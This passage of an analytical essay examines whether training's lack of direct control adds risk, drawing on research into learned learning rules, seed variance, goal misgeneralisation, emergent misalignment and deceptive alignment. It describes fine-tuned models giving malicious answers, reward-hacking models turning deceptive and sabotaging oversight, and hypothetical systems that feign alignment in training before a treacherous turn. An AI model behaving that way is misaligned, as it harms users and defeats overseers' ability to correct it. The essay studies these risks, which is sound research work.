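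The models may still have been Bayesian. Someone who thinks that coins sometimes change should discount old flips, and the networks in Wang and colleagues' experiment with drifting win rates learned to do much the same. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models and to activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal activity. For premise 3, whether the designers would have chosen the model's prior matters more than whether some prior fits its behaviour.

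In one test, Gupta and colleagues told models explicitly how often a coin landed on heads. Models without instruction training largely ignored this and gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-trained models did better but still leaned towards heads. A program under full control, told 20%, would have answered 0.2. The difference is a small, measurable loss of accuracy from not having that control, although these models are far less capable than the best ones of 2026 and may be weak evidence about those.

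### How much training constrains a learner

In 2020, alignment researchers began arguing about the results of Wang and co-authors. Some readers took them as evidence that ordinary training often produces an unwanted optimiser inside a network. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that they followed from "extremely basic RL theory". He reasoned that the best policy for a bandit has to depend on past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so it should be no surprise when it finds one that does.

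Shah added that behaviour alone can't show whether a network searches through possible plans, because a simple habit such as "mostly repeat what worked recently" can also improve its results while its weights are frozen. He also thought that any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning would have to learn quickly while it runs. If so, seeing a network do this is little evidence of whether such systems will be dangerous.

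Hubinger agreed that the results weren't evidence of search and offered another reason to expect them: training comes too late to help with the current action, so the network has to do any learning the action requires. Another participant objected that the training rule could update the weights after every observation, and suggested that a quickly changing tally is better kept in memory than in the weights.

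Demski accepted that the results were only a little evidence, but thinking about them still made him expect more inner alignment problems. He imagined a network that predicts the weather. It might learn that rain usually continues the next day. If the patterns keep changing, though, it has to work out from recent days which pattern currently applies, and with enough variety its method begins to look like general-purpose learning. Training tightly constrains a network that only recognises which familiar task it faces, but constrains it much less as the network moves towards working out new behaviour as it goes along. Demski thought this leaves more room for a system to be good at pursuing the wrong goal.

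The bandit experiments are close to the tightly constrained end. In a game of 20 pulls with two levers, a player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each lever, and there are only 10,626 possible sets of these four numbers. Mikulik and colleagues trained their bandit networks for 100 million steps, an average of more than 9,000 for each set, though some sets come up far more often than others. Training could therefore cover nearly every situation that mattered. No training run can do that for a language model, because there are more possible prompts than anyone could ever write. A close match to Bayes in bandits is good evidence for premise 3 there, but much weaker evidence for it in a general learner.

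Another commenter worried that restrictions on the training process might not apply to the network it produces. For example, limiting how much each training step changes the weights doesn't limit how fast the finished network changes its behaviour within an episode, since its memory can change completely in a single step. The same commenter pointed out that if a safety case depends on a system being unable to do something, it may stop holding if the system can learn while it runs. But a system that only recognises familiar tasks isn't necessarily safe either, because people may misjudge which tasks it can already do.

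Shah's argument explains why a learned learner should do well on its training tasks. Demski's argument is about situations that training doesn't reach, where a good average score guarantees very little. Premise 3 requires the learner to stay close to the intended rule in those situations too, and whether it does depends on which solution training selects among those that fit the data.

### Evolution as an analogy

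People who expect learning algorithms that arise from training to be dangerous often compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it produced brains that learn within a lifetime. Yet people pursue many things other than having descendants. In this analogy, designers play the part of natural selection and have little control over what the resulting learner pursues.

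Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people probably won't create artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most of what people can, through a process like evolution. He defined the analogy by three conditions. First, people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. Second, the search does most of the design work, so people don't understand how the inner algorithm learns. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes expected at least one of these conditions to fail.

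Byrnes's main reason was that people are good at designing learning algorithms. Automated search is most useful for programs that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of computation and rest on a few simple principles. People had invented every well-known learning algorithm at the time, and as far as Byrnes knew, attempts to learn new ones mostly adjusted a few settings in a human-written design. He suggested comparing the genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run.

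Designers lack control over different things in Byrnes's two cases. If they write the learning algorithm, they know how the system turns experience into behaviour, but they still don't write what it learns. If a search finds the algorithm, they may not even know how it turns experience into behaviour. Byrnes said he had no idea which case would be easier to make safe, and he expected hard inner alignment problems in both.

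Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, criticised the evolution analogy on different grounds, in response to the claim that an inner learner will suddenly outpace the process that trained it, as human culture outpaced natural selection. By his estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Almost everything the brain learns is lost at death. Once culture could preserve even one ten-thousandth of that learning, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times as fast as evolution had improved genes. AI developers don't train a system through billions of updates and then delete it after each small change to its design, so Pope saw no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

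He also denied that human goals show what happens when a trained system meets a new environment. A person who grows up in a modern city learns from different experiences than someone on the ancient savannah did, so their brain is the product of a different training run. The maze agent that walks to the barrel, by contrast, has the same weights it had in training.

Byrnes later agreed that evolution isn't a close analogy for AI training but thought a similar worry remains without it. He imagined a designer called Ev who built human beings 100,000 years ago and gave them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food. She would be astonished to find them eating ice cream and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. They learned, invented things and changed their own surroundings, without anyone moving them to a new environment, until her choices had effects she never expected.

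This version avoids Pope's objections because Ev designs the drives herself, but it is less clearly about lack of control. Ev rewarded sweetness when she wanted good nutrition, so even a perfectly controlled brain that pursued sweetness as instructed would like ice cream. Her surprise shows that a learner can create its own distribution shift and so expose gaps in the specification. Lack of control would add risk only if the harm came from people wanting something other than what she rewarded.

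### A learning rule found by machine

In 2021 Byrnes said that he knew of no leading system whose learning algorithm came from a search. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published the year before, had already described a method for discovering an entire update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The method found an alternative to the value function, an estimate of future reward that is one of the basic ideas of reinforcement learning.

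Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in *Nature*, describe a discovered rule that beats or matches the best rules people have written on several difficult benchmarks. The rule is itself a neural network, which they call the meta-network. The search for it works like this:

1. Many agents play in separate environments. Each one chooses actions and also makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody has defined.
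2. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and produces a loss, the quantity that the agent then changes its weights to reduce. At first the meta-network is random, so the agents learn nothing useful.
3. The software measures how well the agents perform after learning in this way. It calculates how to change the meta-network so that they would have performed better.
4. After many rounds, the researchers fix the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

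*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57, the learning rule discovered on 57 Atari video games, scored 13.86 on those games and outperformed earlier rules designed by hand. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, so a few extreme ones can't dominate it. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

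The search had used the same 57 games, so the rule's performance elsewhere is a better test. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels that its search had not used. A later version, Disco103, came from a search that included ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks, and was stronger still. Both versions did well in games that neither search had used, including NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. Some of these games had completely different observations and actions from those used in the searches.

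The discovered rule differs from familiar ones. Oh and colleagues found that its extra predictions had come to represent useful quantities, such as large rewards in the near future and how uncertain the agent's own choices would be. This complicates premise 3. In a bandit, the best rule is known and training can reach it, so a learned learner behaves almost the same way as a textbook rule. In Atari games, the rules people had written were well short of the best possible, and a search that rewarded performance moved away from them.

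The researchers still chose the environments and their rewards, the measure of performance, the design of the meta-network and the information it receives. They also decided that agents would learn by reducing a loss, but they did not write the loss itself. A standard learning rule contains no description of good behaviour. Anyone can check this when the rule is written as an equation, but nobody can check it just by reading the weights of a meta-network. The meta-network's success in unfamiliar games suggests that it is fairly general, but it could also encode behaviour that helped in the games used to find it, and pass that behaviour on to every agent it trains.

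Designers with full control could avoid this by going back to a rule they wrote, but their agents would then get lower scores. Premise 1 assumes that designers would use their control to install the best rule they can specify. If the rules that score best are ones nobody wrote, designers have a reason to give up some of their control.

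## Whether training finds the intended solution among those that fit the data

If designers went back to a learning rule written by people, they would know how their agents learn, but not which program training would produce from the many that fit the data. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect training to produce the wrong one. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to a 2025 summary by AI Frontiers. One reason, Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is that "you don't get what you train for."

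Soares again used evolution as his example. It gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them well until they invented foods like Oreos. New technology turned a small difference between what they pursued and what was good for them into a large one, and Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to carry over just as badly. Christiano prefers to compare training to selective breeding. He thinks careful breeders who kept selecting for friendliness could plausibly get far beyond current human abilities before the method broke down.

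Neither comparison isolates the effect of lacking direct control. Natural selection may have rewarded the wrong thing, like the designer who rewarded sweetness when she wanted good nutrition. Breeders who adjust what they select for are changing the specification. A better test holds fixed everything the designers chose and varies only what they left to chance.

### One specification, a hundred runs

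At least two parts of an ordinary training run are random, the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Both depend on the random seed, a number that starts the software's random number generator, and designers rarely care which seed they use. Two runs that differ only in their seeds have the same objective, data and learning rule, so the specification can't explain any difference in how the resulting networks behave.

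In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, training each a little further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a final layer and the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs like those used in training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average.

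A network can do well on that task by assuming that a sentence follows from any other that contains all its words. This shortcut fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like these, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. On another type of sentence it ranged from 4% to 76%. But the runs were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories, so the seed determined only some of what the networks learned.

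If the specification includes the ordinary meaning of "follows from", a fully controlled program would get all the doctor-and-lawyer pairs right, and even the best run falls 34 percentage points short of that. If the specification is only the labelled pairs, the shortcut is one of many programs that fit them. McCoy and colleagues suspect that a network with weak inductive biases is equally likely to learn any of many such solutions, and that more consistent results may require stronger biases.

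In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for the same problem in the kinds of systems that companies and hospitals use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on new examples of the kind they were trained on. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times with different random seeds and tested the resulting networks on altered or unusual pictures.

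| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Most runs scored between 15% and 25% on pixelated pictures, although their scores on ordinary ones were nearly identical. Ten medical eye-scan classifiers that differed only in their fine-tuning seed also varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. With BERT, the seed affected how much a network relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. The correlation between the networks' associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while their task scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

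The table also shows that pixelation lowered the average run's score by 56 points, far more than the difference between a lucky run and an unlucky one. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a model does better on the training data by using the wrong feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training data, so the best classifier for those data would use it, and every seed should produce the same fault.

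A fault that all seeds share can come from the data, but it can also come from a preference built into the architecture or the learning rule, like the maze agent's preference for colour over shape. Rerunning the training with another seed would not reveal that preference, because every run has it, so the spread between seeds measures only part of what designers don't control.

### Luck in pretraining

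The closest recent equivalent to the older work on BERT and ResNet-50 also uses small models, but many more of them. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 transformers of the same design on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data left out the cities' coordinates, so the networks had to learn a map from the statements. The runs differed only in their starting weights and data order, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band.

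Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network on the new task of working out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Each test question mixed cities from the two groups. Accuracy on the test questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 216 of the 278 networks scored no higher than about 0.2.

Designers would have had trouble predicting which networks could handle mixed questions. Most networks did well on new questions of the familiar kind (median 0.89), whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. Of the 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss, only two scored 0.30 or more on mixed questions, about as many as one would expect from 27 picked at random.

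These figures give a rough estimate of how much the lack of control lowered scores. Based on the number of networks in each range of scores, the average on mixed questions was at most 0.24. Designers who could choose the program would do at least as well as the best run, which scored 0.50, so leaving the choice to chance lowered the score by at least 0.26 on average.

The networks differed in their internal maps. When Yang and Park fed a network the cities' true coordinates, its accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates made no difference. Training two poor networks to reproduce a good one's internal map raised their scores to 0.28 and 0.27, while training the poor networks to imitate its outputs left them at about 0.07. Two networks can thus agree on most familiar text and still differ in whatever determines how they handle a new task, which makes it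 harder to check a system by its ordinary behaviour.

Copying internal states also worked in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models, where it raised one model's score on unfamiliar two-step questions from 0.256 to 0.403. The Pythia models tested had at most 410 million weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Retraining a leading model from scratch hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so nobody knows how widely those runs would vary.

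*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the random seed affects how harmful a fine-tuned model is. The researchers fine-tuned each of several small language models five times on the same data and scored how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. But every fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than the one it started from, so here too most of the problem was common to all the runs.

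### Mistakes that every run makes

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin wasn't unlucky either, since Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with several seeds. They call it goal misgeneralisation: the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues something else. To tell this apart from mere blundering, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward R and averages over the possibilities,

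p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is the prior weight of each possible reward. The other averages in the same way over behaviours that have no goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does.

In another game from Langosco and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

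Rohin Shah and co-authors argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a correct specification can't rule this out, because inductive bias and chance still decide between solutions that score equally well in training. Several of their examples are harder to blame on missing information than the coin:

- An agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Its training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were around for nearly all of that time. In longer episodes it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples, even though no shield had ever earned it a reward.
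- An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too. It could observe the negative rewards piling up, and carried on.
- Gopher, a 2021 language model, received ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. Asked for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values.

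In each case, the designers had supplied a reward, a signal the agent could see, or a sentence in the prompt that distinguished the right behaviour from the wrong one. A program that followed the specification would have used this information, so the harm from ignoring it is added risk in the strict sense.

A tree-chopping agent from the same paper is a less clear case. It was rewarded for felling trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer remained, and it kept learning throughout. It became good enough at chopping to wipe out nearly all the trees, and learned to leave some standing only after a long period of almost no reward. When the researchers made it impossible for trees to regrow once none were left, the agent drove them extinct. But until the trees ran short, the agent had little evidence of how regrowth worked. A perfect Bayesian learner that started out equally ignorant might have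 made the same mistake. In that case, full control over the program would not have helped unless the designers also built in some knowledge of trees.

### Whether more varied data is enough

The usual reply is that goal misgeneralisation is a data problem. Moving the coin in a few training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. When Shah and co-authors trained the apple-collecting agent on episodes of 100 steps, it met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on the full 200. On this view, designers should focus on the training data, and wanting control over the weights is a distraction.

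Varying the training data is good practical advice, but it doesn't show that the added risk was zero. CoinRun gives a reward for reaching the coin wherever it is, so a fully controlled program that followed the reward would have gone to the moved coin without any extra levels. The trained agent needed those levels to learn to do the same, so the varied data reduced a risk that the lack of direct control had added.

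Designers also have to know which kind of variety is missing. CoinRun's level generator already varied the layout enough for the agent to get past obstacles it had never seen, but it always put the coin at the end. A little variety also doesn't always help as much as it did in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese. They placed the cheese somewhere in a region around the top right-hand corner and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become unreliable well before that.

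Another option is to change the learning method. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It then continued learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, and generalised correctly even though it received no information about reward in those levels. The new levels are extra data, but nobody had to label them. So what the designers had rewarded doesn't fully explain the original failure.

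### Gradient descent as Bayesian sampling

If inductive bias so often decides the outcome, it would help to know where it comes from. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea that it is mostly there before training begins. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary form of gradient descent that uses a small batch of examples at each step. Their main experiment went as follows:

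1. They took a collection of handwritten digits and asked only whether each digit was odd or even. They set aside 100 digits as a test and treated two networks as the same function if they labelled those 100 identically. That leaves 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30.
2. They trained a network on 10,000 other digits a million times, with new random starting weights each time, and stopped each run when it got every training digit right. Then they counted how often each function came up.
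3. They estimated how often each function would come up if somebody set the weights at random, did no training at all, and kept only the networks that happened to get all 10,000 digits right. Nobody could do this literally, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks.

The procedure in step 3 is Bayesian updating. The prior P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and for every function that fits the training data,

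P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

The two sets of frequencies matched closely. For the most common functions, they typically agreed to within a factor of ten, on a scale where the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.70% of the probability under gradient descent and 99.96% under random sampling. The average error on the test digits was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for sampling. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for other kinds of network, for film reviews and pictures of clothing, and for several variants of gradient descent.

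A close match between gradient descent and Bayesian updating supports premise 3. Hubinger thought most of the danger came from the differences between them. If those differences are small, training adds few quirks of its own, and the trained network is a draw from the posterior of a standard learning rule.

However, a trained network is only one draw from the posterior. Suppose the posterior in the maze is 0.3 for "door" and 0.7 for "red". Of 100 networks trained with different seeds, about 30 would head for doors and 70 for red things. Bayesian sampling therefore predicts a wide spread between seeds where the data leave a question open, so the results from BERT don't contradict those of Mingard and colleagues. But a single network follows only one of the two hypotheses, so unlike the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues, it can't stop and ask when they disagree.

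The match also concerns a prior that nobody chose to express what the network should do. Mingard and colleagues measured the match in small tasks with two possible answers, using test examples of the same kind as the training examples. They didn't check whether gradient descent and random sampling also agree on cases unlike the training examples, such as a blue door.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) connects this result to the "volume hypothesis", which holds that networks generalise well because good solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones. Earlier experiments on the hypothesis had given conflicting results, and in some of them gradient descent did clearly better than random guessing. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) offers an explanation. In three architectures and two datasets, the advantage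 of gradient descent generally shrank as the training data grew. If that holds for large models, which train on enormous amounts of data, the Bayesian picture should fit them better than it fits small experiments, though nobody can test this on them directly.

The prior that Mingard and colleagues describe strongly favours simple functions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats this preference as a form of data compression, in which the network behaves as if it were minimising

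length of the rule + length of the data once the rule is known

This explains why so few displaced coins can have such a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose "run right" takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than "go to the coin". If the coin is always on the right, "run right" stays 1,000 bits shorter however many levels are added. If running right fails in 2% of levels, recording which ones takes about 0.14 bits per level, so "go to the coin" gives the shorter total after a little over 7,000 levels. The amount of data therefore affects which feature is preferred only if the data contain some exceptions.

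### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and co-authors accidentally found an unintended solution that, unlike the one in the mazes, extended far beyond the training task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two of their controls. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

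In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using three seeds for each model. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

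*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models gave misaligned answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Each model answered each of 168 questions from outside its subject eight times. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the financial model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%.

These experiments are extreme because the researchers deliberately filled the training data with bad answers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, though the models did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Correct data may also carry some risk. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real people's answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused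 more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen datasets and finds that susceptibility varies a lot, with no clear relation to model size. It uses one seed for each combination, so some of that variation may be due to chance.

The share of the misbehaviour that counts as added risk depends on how much of the model's training is included in the specification. The programming examples alone don't cover how to respond to a user who needs money, so a broadly malicious program is one of many that fit them. But GPT-4o had already been trained to be harmless. If the specification includes that training, a fully controlled program would write insecure code and otherwise behave well, so nearly all the malice outside coding is added risk.

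A defender of premise 3 can answer that a sensible Bayesian might have drawn the same conclusion from the data. Suppose a helpful assistant slips a hidden flaw into someone's code one time in a hundred, and a malicious assistant always does. A single flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 100. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a lesson, either assistant would supply it, so the odds would not change. This reasoning fits Betley and co-authors' control very well.

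In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, however, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that the model takes on a malicious character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close various prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more "evil" the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Simply instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide some of the variation among individual answers, and the AI judge's scores agreed only moderately with human scores.

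They also found that rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the misalignment rate by about half on average. A learner that had inferred malice from the content of the advice should be much less sensitive to its format. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, report a similar sensitivity to the length of the answers. In their first experiments, a model that had gone back to good financial advice seemed to resist a second round of bad advice, but this resistance disappeared once they made the good and bad answers equally long. Nobody would have written a prior that treats the length or layout of an answer as such strong evidence about whether to be malicious.

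Giving bad advice about money and behaving normally otherwise would fit the data just as well as general misalignment, which leaves the question of why training doesn't find that narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and co-authors, who found that the general solution is much easier for training to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had already suspected something similar, because reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so if a reward is enough to produce general malice, the model probably already had some representation of it.

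Zhang and colleagues tried to push training towards a less harmful solution by changing how the step size varied over time. They fine-tuned the same model on the same risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, and found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved noticeably better on unrelated questions.

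## Whether a learned system's errors are worse than ordinary errors

A model that gives malicious answers to a quarter of unrelated questions probably won't pass its first tests. Premise 4 is about the errors that remain in a system after it passes them. According to the premise, these errors do no more harm than ordinary ones, and engineers have long experience with programs that are occasionally wrong.

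In a 2020 post, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked, *Why is pseudo-alignment "worse" than other ways ML can fail to generalize?* "Pseudo-alignment" is Hubinger and colleagues' term for when a learned optimiser's goal agrees with the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere. Machine learning has always produced systems that work in training and fail in unfamiliar conditions. An agent that walks to a red barrel because it learned the wrong goal and an agent that gets stuck in a corner both fail to leave the maze, so it isn't obvious why having a wrong goal should make the failure worse.

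The usual argument that a learned system's errors are worse than ordinary ones is that a system with a wrong goal stays competent. Demski gave a different reason in the 2021 exchange with Wentworth. We can usually judge a prior by its average error, which a single disaster hardly changes, or by how rare its mistakes become in the long run. Demski called these "mundane issues" and thought they left out the central problem of rare but catastrophic errors.

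### A thousand errors in a billion decisions

Suppose a system makes a billion decisions, and that a mistake on any of 1,000 of them would cause a disaster. Its error rate is one in a million, so it makes 1,000 mistakes. If they fall at random, the expected number of disasters is

1,000 × (1,000 / 1,000,000,000) = 0.001

If something places the same 1,000 mistakes on the dangerous decisions, the expected number of dangerous mistakes is 1,000. The system is right 99.9999% of the time in both cases, so a guarantee about average accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

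Ordinary errors aren't spread randomly across all decisions either. Networks often do worse on unusual inputs, and dangerous decisions may be unusual. Suppose all the mistakes fall at random among 100,000 unusual decisions, which include all the dangerous ones.

| Where the 1,000 mistakes fall | Expected disasters |
|---|---|
| At random among all decisions | 0.001 |
| At random among the 100,000 unusual decisions | 10 |
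| On the dangerous decisions | 1,000 |

The increase from 0.001 to 10 requires only that a system be worse at unfamiliar things, not that it have a goal or a plan. This supports nostalgebraist's suspicion that plain failure to generalise could account for much of the danger. It also counts against premise 4, because the earlier calculation of added risk assumed that every harm was the same size. If a fully controlled program would have made none of these mistakes, the added risk is the whole figure in the right-hand column.

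Testing a random million of the billion decisions would turn up one mistake on average in all three cases, so counting mistakes would not show where they fall. If testers could recognise dangerous decisions, they would do much better to test all 1,000 of those directly. Demski similarly argued that even if designers measure a system by its expected usefulness instead of its accuracy, they still have to average over some distribution of situations, and the system can look fine on that distribution but be catastrophic in the real world.

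Direct testing would show whether a learned system's errors are worse than ordinary errors if the system behaved the same way in tests as in use, but some deceptive systems might not.

### Errors that point the same way

Mistakes also do more damage if they are all in the same direction. A bookkeeping program might make 1,000 mistakes of £1 each. If each mistake is equally likely to add or subtract a pound, the account ends up off by about £25 on average. If every mistake subtracts a pound, the account ends up £1,000 short.

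In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski considers what could produce such systematic errors. A system may learn one bad behaviour by carrying a useful habit too far. That gives little reason to expect a second, and even less to expect one that serves the same end. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* compares an ordinary image classifier to an insect that mates with anything that has a red dot on it. Such an insect would try to mate with the Japanese flag, but this mistake wouldn't lead it to do other things to protect the flag.

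If a system represents a goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two to decide what to do, a wrong goal can produce many different bad behaviours that all serve it, including ones that never came up in training. Demski thinks this structure may be the critical property to look for, though not the only thing to guard against.

A system can pursue a wrong goal effectively without searching through possible plans. Calculus can find the highest point of a curve without trying one candidate after another, and a network might compute its actions in a similar way. Demski argues that two systems that are equally effective at reaching a wrong goal are equally concerning, however they do it. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a definition this broad covers any highly competent system. Demski then proposed leaving out systems that are totally myopic,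 such as a question-answering program that optimizes only its answer to the current question. Its answers may be wrong, but they don't push the world toward any particular outcome.

Li and colleagues found that, in emergent misalignment, malicious answers were most common in conversations similar to the fine-tuning data. This pattern fits a model overextending a habit better than one acquiring a single bad goal, since a goal should matter just as much in conversations that look nothing like the training examples.

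### Deceptive alignment

The argument for deliberately placed errors goes back to Hubinger and colleagues, who described a kind of learned optimiser they called deceptively aligned. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* defines it as a model that appears aligned in training "for the instrumental reason of being selected by the training process". Demski lists what this requires:

1. The system contains an optimiser. Hubinger means one that searches, but Demski thinks other definitions would do.
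2. The optimiser's objective differs from the training objective.
3. The objective extends over many rounds of training, so that the system cares about what happens later.
4. The system understands the training process and its own place in it.
5. It cooperates with training in order to preserve its objective.

Hubinger and colleagues add that the system must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Otherwise, it would have to keep behaving well forever.

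Suppose the maze agent wants red things but knows that the learning rule will change its weights if it doesn't go to doors. It therefore goes to doors, including blue ones, throughout training. It earns full reward, so the learning rule has nothing to correct. Adding blue doors to the training mazes would have fixed the simpler agent that mistook "red" for "door", but it has no effect on this one. Demski explains that a system like this can raise its training score by learning more about the world, including what its designers want, without changing its own goal.

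The system would then behave well while training could still correct it and badly once correction was no longer possible, which is the worst time for errors. Alignment researchers call this change a treacherous turn. Demski notes that in practice this is the same as having values that generalise poorly, since the system does well in training and then does something else in use. So nostalgebraist was right that a treacherous turn is a failure to generalise, but it differs from most such failures because the errors come when training can no longer correct them.

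The argument needs all of the conditions to hold at once, and each may fail. Shimi doubted that training would get that far, because a system has to be fairly good at deception before it gains anything from it. If a network begins with only a slight deceptive tendency, small changes to the weights might both improve its score and make it less deceptive. Demski agreed that this depends on the training method, but said that anyone who relies on a network starting out safe has to show that it does.

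Demski gave an argument that training on ordinary examples could produce a system that behaves badly on others. On some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network already contains many partial solutions before training begins, and training picks out one that works. A second training procedure could teach the same behaviour on the ordinary examples but bad behaviour on a few others. If the solution it would find is already in the network, ordinary training could find it too, since that solution does equally well on the ordinary examples. Demski originally thought this conclusion was silly and took it as a reason to doubt those versions of the hypothesis, but later became less sure. Even if the argument works, it only shows that a dangerous solution is available, not that training is likely to find it.

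### Counting goals

People often try to fill that gap with a counting argument. Almost any long-term goal, whether collecting red things or proving theorems, gives a system that understands its training a reason to cooperate for now. The designers intended only a few of these goals. So among the systems that score perfectly in training, far more are deceptive than honest, and training will probably produce a deceptive one. Joe Carlsmith argues more cautiously in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

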